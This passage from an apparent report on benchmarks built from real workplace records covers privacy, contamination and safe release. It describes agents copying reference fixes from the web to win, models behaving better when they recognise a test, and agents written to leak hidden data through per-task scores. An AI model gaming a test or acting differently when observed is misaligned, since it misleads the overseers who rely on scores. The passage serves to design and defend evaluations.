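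The winning score therefore did not measure what the organizers wanted to know. The same could happen in an agent test. CropChat's reference solutions come from public repositories, so an agent with web access could recognize a project and copy the fix. Running the test offline prevents copying from the web, but a model may have seen the code in training. A private archive is safer unless part of it was once public. If an agent found the public history of Jansen's directory program, it would get both the repair and the name of the person behind `user_417` from the same page.

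Developers can test whether an agent is looking up answers by running each task with and without web access. If web access raises scores mostly on tasks with a public counterpart, the agent probably is, and its search history can confirm it.

### Whether cleaned records look like a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in deployment. Placeholders like `user_417` might reveal the test, but there is little evidence that they do.

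Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99–100% for conventional tests. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called `solution.py`.

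OpenAI had also removed identifying information from the real conversations, so any gaps or placeholders this left rarely made the model suspect a test. But the researchers didn't compare the same conversations with original names, placeholders and false names. A simulated workplace would also show placeholders far more often than an ordinary chat. Consistent false names are probably more realistic, and a developer could check by running a detector on all three versions.

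The evidence on synthetic stand-ins for tools is somewhat better. When OpenAI tests a new model on its employees' coding sessions, another model imitates the tools so that the new one can't damage live systems. A judge then sees the real and simulated endings of a session side by side and has to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real session in 11.6% of cases with a basic simulator and in 49.5% with a better-informed one, which is about what guessing would give. A tested agent can't make this side-by-side comparison, so it would presumably find even the basic simulation harder to recognize than the judge did.

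The improvement came from using real material, which created a privacy risk. The simulator could use the original session, the code as it was at the time, read-only company services, and tool responses from other conversations. One employee's data could therefore appear in a test built from another employee's session.

### Public, vetted and hosted access

| | Public download | Vetted access | Hosted environment that returns only scores |
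|---|---|---|---|
| Who could identify people | Anyone, for as long as copies exist | Approved recipients and anyone who steals their copy | The host's staff, and to some extent the people who submit agents |
| How much real detail can stay | Least | More | Most |
| Who can repeat a result | Anyone | Other approved teams | Teams the host admits, while it keeps the system running |
| Who can find faulty tasks | Anyone | Approved teams | The host and its auditors |

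Public download suits records like OpenRCA's, which have few people in them. It also lets readers look for errors in the test that the OpenRCA team overlooked. The team discarded 77 of 412 failures for reasons such as telemetry that was missing or didn't match the recorded cause. But once data is public, nobody can take it back, as AOL found within days of releasing its own.

Sharing data only with vetted recipients lets publishers include more detail, but it relies on those recipients keeping their promises. The rules for Google's search data back up such promises with audits and separate storage, which many benchmark publishers couldn't afford to supervise.

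A hosted environment keeps the records in one place. The host runs the submitted agent, ideally with a copy of the model on its own machines, and returns a score. This is the best choice for tickets and messages, but scores can leak information. Someone could write an agent that solves task 12 only if the archive mentions a hospital, then learn whether it does from the result for that task. If the host reports each task's result separately, a benchmark with 100 tasks could answer up to 100 such yes-or-no questions. Eleven answers are enough to tell 2,000 employees apart, because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

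If the host reports only the total, there are 101 possible scores, so a submitter learns at most as much as from six or seven yes-or-no answers. The submitter could learn more by trying again, so the host also has to limit the number of attempts and review unusual agents. The host could publish a few invented tasks in the same format to let outsiders inspect the grading without seeing the archive.

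### A trial with 200 of 2,000 employees

Suppose a company wants to release tickets, chats and job records covering 2,000 employees. It gives a tester the names and public profiles of 200 employees picked at random, and the tester tries to find each one in the cleaned archive. The company checks every answer against its list of which token replaced each name, and none is correct.

This doesn't mean that nobody can be identified. If a share p of the staff is identifiable, the chance that 200 random targets include none of them is about

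(1 − p)²⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is 1.49%. The usual 95% upper bound is therefore about 1.5%, or 30 of the 2,000 employees. If the tester had identified one person, the bound would have been 2.35%, or 47 employees.

The formula treats the staff as endless. Because the sample covers a tenth of the company, an exact calculation gives a slightly lower bound of 28 people. Larger samples reduce it quickly:

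| Random targets, none identified | Employees who might still be identifiable (exact 95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 28 |
| 500 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

An attacker using language-model agents to do the searching has little reason to stop at 200. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per attempt to identify forum users. At that rate, trying all 2,000 employees would cost $2,000 to $8,000, which is small compared with what buyers have offered for company archives.

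Even the zero in the last row applies only to this tester's methods and knowledge. A former colleague who remembers the morning at the hospital, or a model released next year, might succeed where the tester failed. The trial covers only employees, so it does not test whether the customer Albers or Jansen's son could be identified. It measures how often an attack would succeed, but not how likely an attack is.

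Random sampling can miss a small group that is especially exposed. If five engineers have published much of their code, there is a 59% chance that a sample of 200 contains none of them. The company should test such people in addition to the random sample and report their results separately, because combining the results would mean the bound no longer described the staff as a whole.

### A release procedure

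Each step in this order prevents a failure that the later steps would find hard to repair:

1. **Decide what the test should measure, and use invented records if they are enough.** This avoids exposing employees for realism that the result doesn't need. TelemetrySuffBench measured the effects of redaction without any real records.

2. **Settle who may approve the use, and exclude whole categories of records.** Someone with authority over the data should decide, and employees should have a say, as they did through their union in the Spirit Airlines sale. This prevents an unauthorized release like AOL's, and avoids leaving the judgment to individuals, as OpenAI's contractor program does.

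3. **Choose the tasks, then copy only the records they need.** If Jansen's repair needs two days of chat, the other thirteen years only add material for an attacker to combine.

4. **Choose the form of access before cleaning.** A publisher who cleans an archive for a hosted test and later offers it for download has prepared for the wrong attacker.

5. **Clean all the tools together.** Use the same substitute for a person in the log, ticket and chat, and change it between tasks where possible. Rewrite or drop revealing messages, and round exact counts and times that the task doesn't need. This prevents a username from surviving in a file path after the program has deleted it from the user column, and makes it harder to recognize a customer by the number of rows.

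6. **Check that every task still has one answer.** Run the known repair in the cleaned workspace, and look for incidents that now appear identical but have different causes. Otherwise the benchmark may reward lucky guesses.

7. **Have an independent team attack the complete workspace.** Give the team a staff list, web access and current agents, and include customers and relatives among the targets. A search for leftover names would miss the leave, the hearing and the hospital.

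8. **Repair what the team found, then test again with new targets or a new team.** A cleaner who knows which 200 people the team looked for can protect those 200 and leave the others exposed. If the first trial covered everyone, a new team is the only fresh check.

9. **Control where the agent can send data.** Block the web or supply a fixed set of pages, and run the model on machines that the contract covers. This prevents the agent from looking up people and from winning the way the Kaggle team did.

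10. **Treat transcripts as a new release.** Publish scores alone, or clean and attack the transcripts separately, and keep both them and the tasks out of training unless the approval covers it. Otherwise one missed name can reappear in every run and perhaps in a model.

11. **Keep a record of every release and set a date for the next attack.** Before adding new months or tasks, test them together with the old ones, because two harmless releases can identify someone in combination. Withdraw a hosted test if a newer agent starts finding people in it. For a public download, withdrawal won't recover the copies, so the publisher has to allow for better attackers before the first release.
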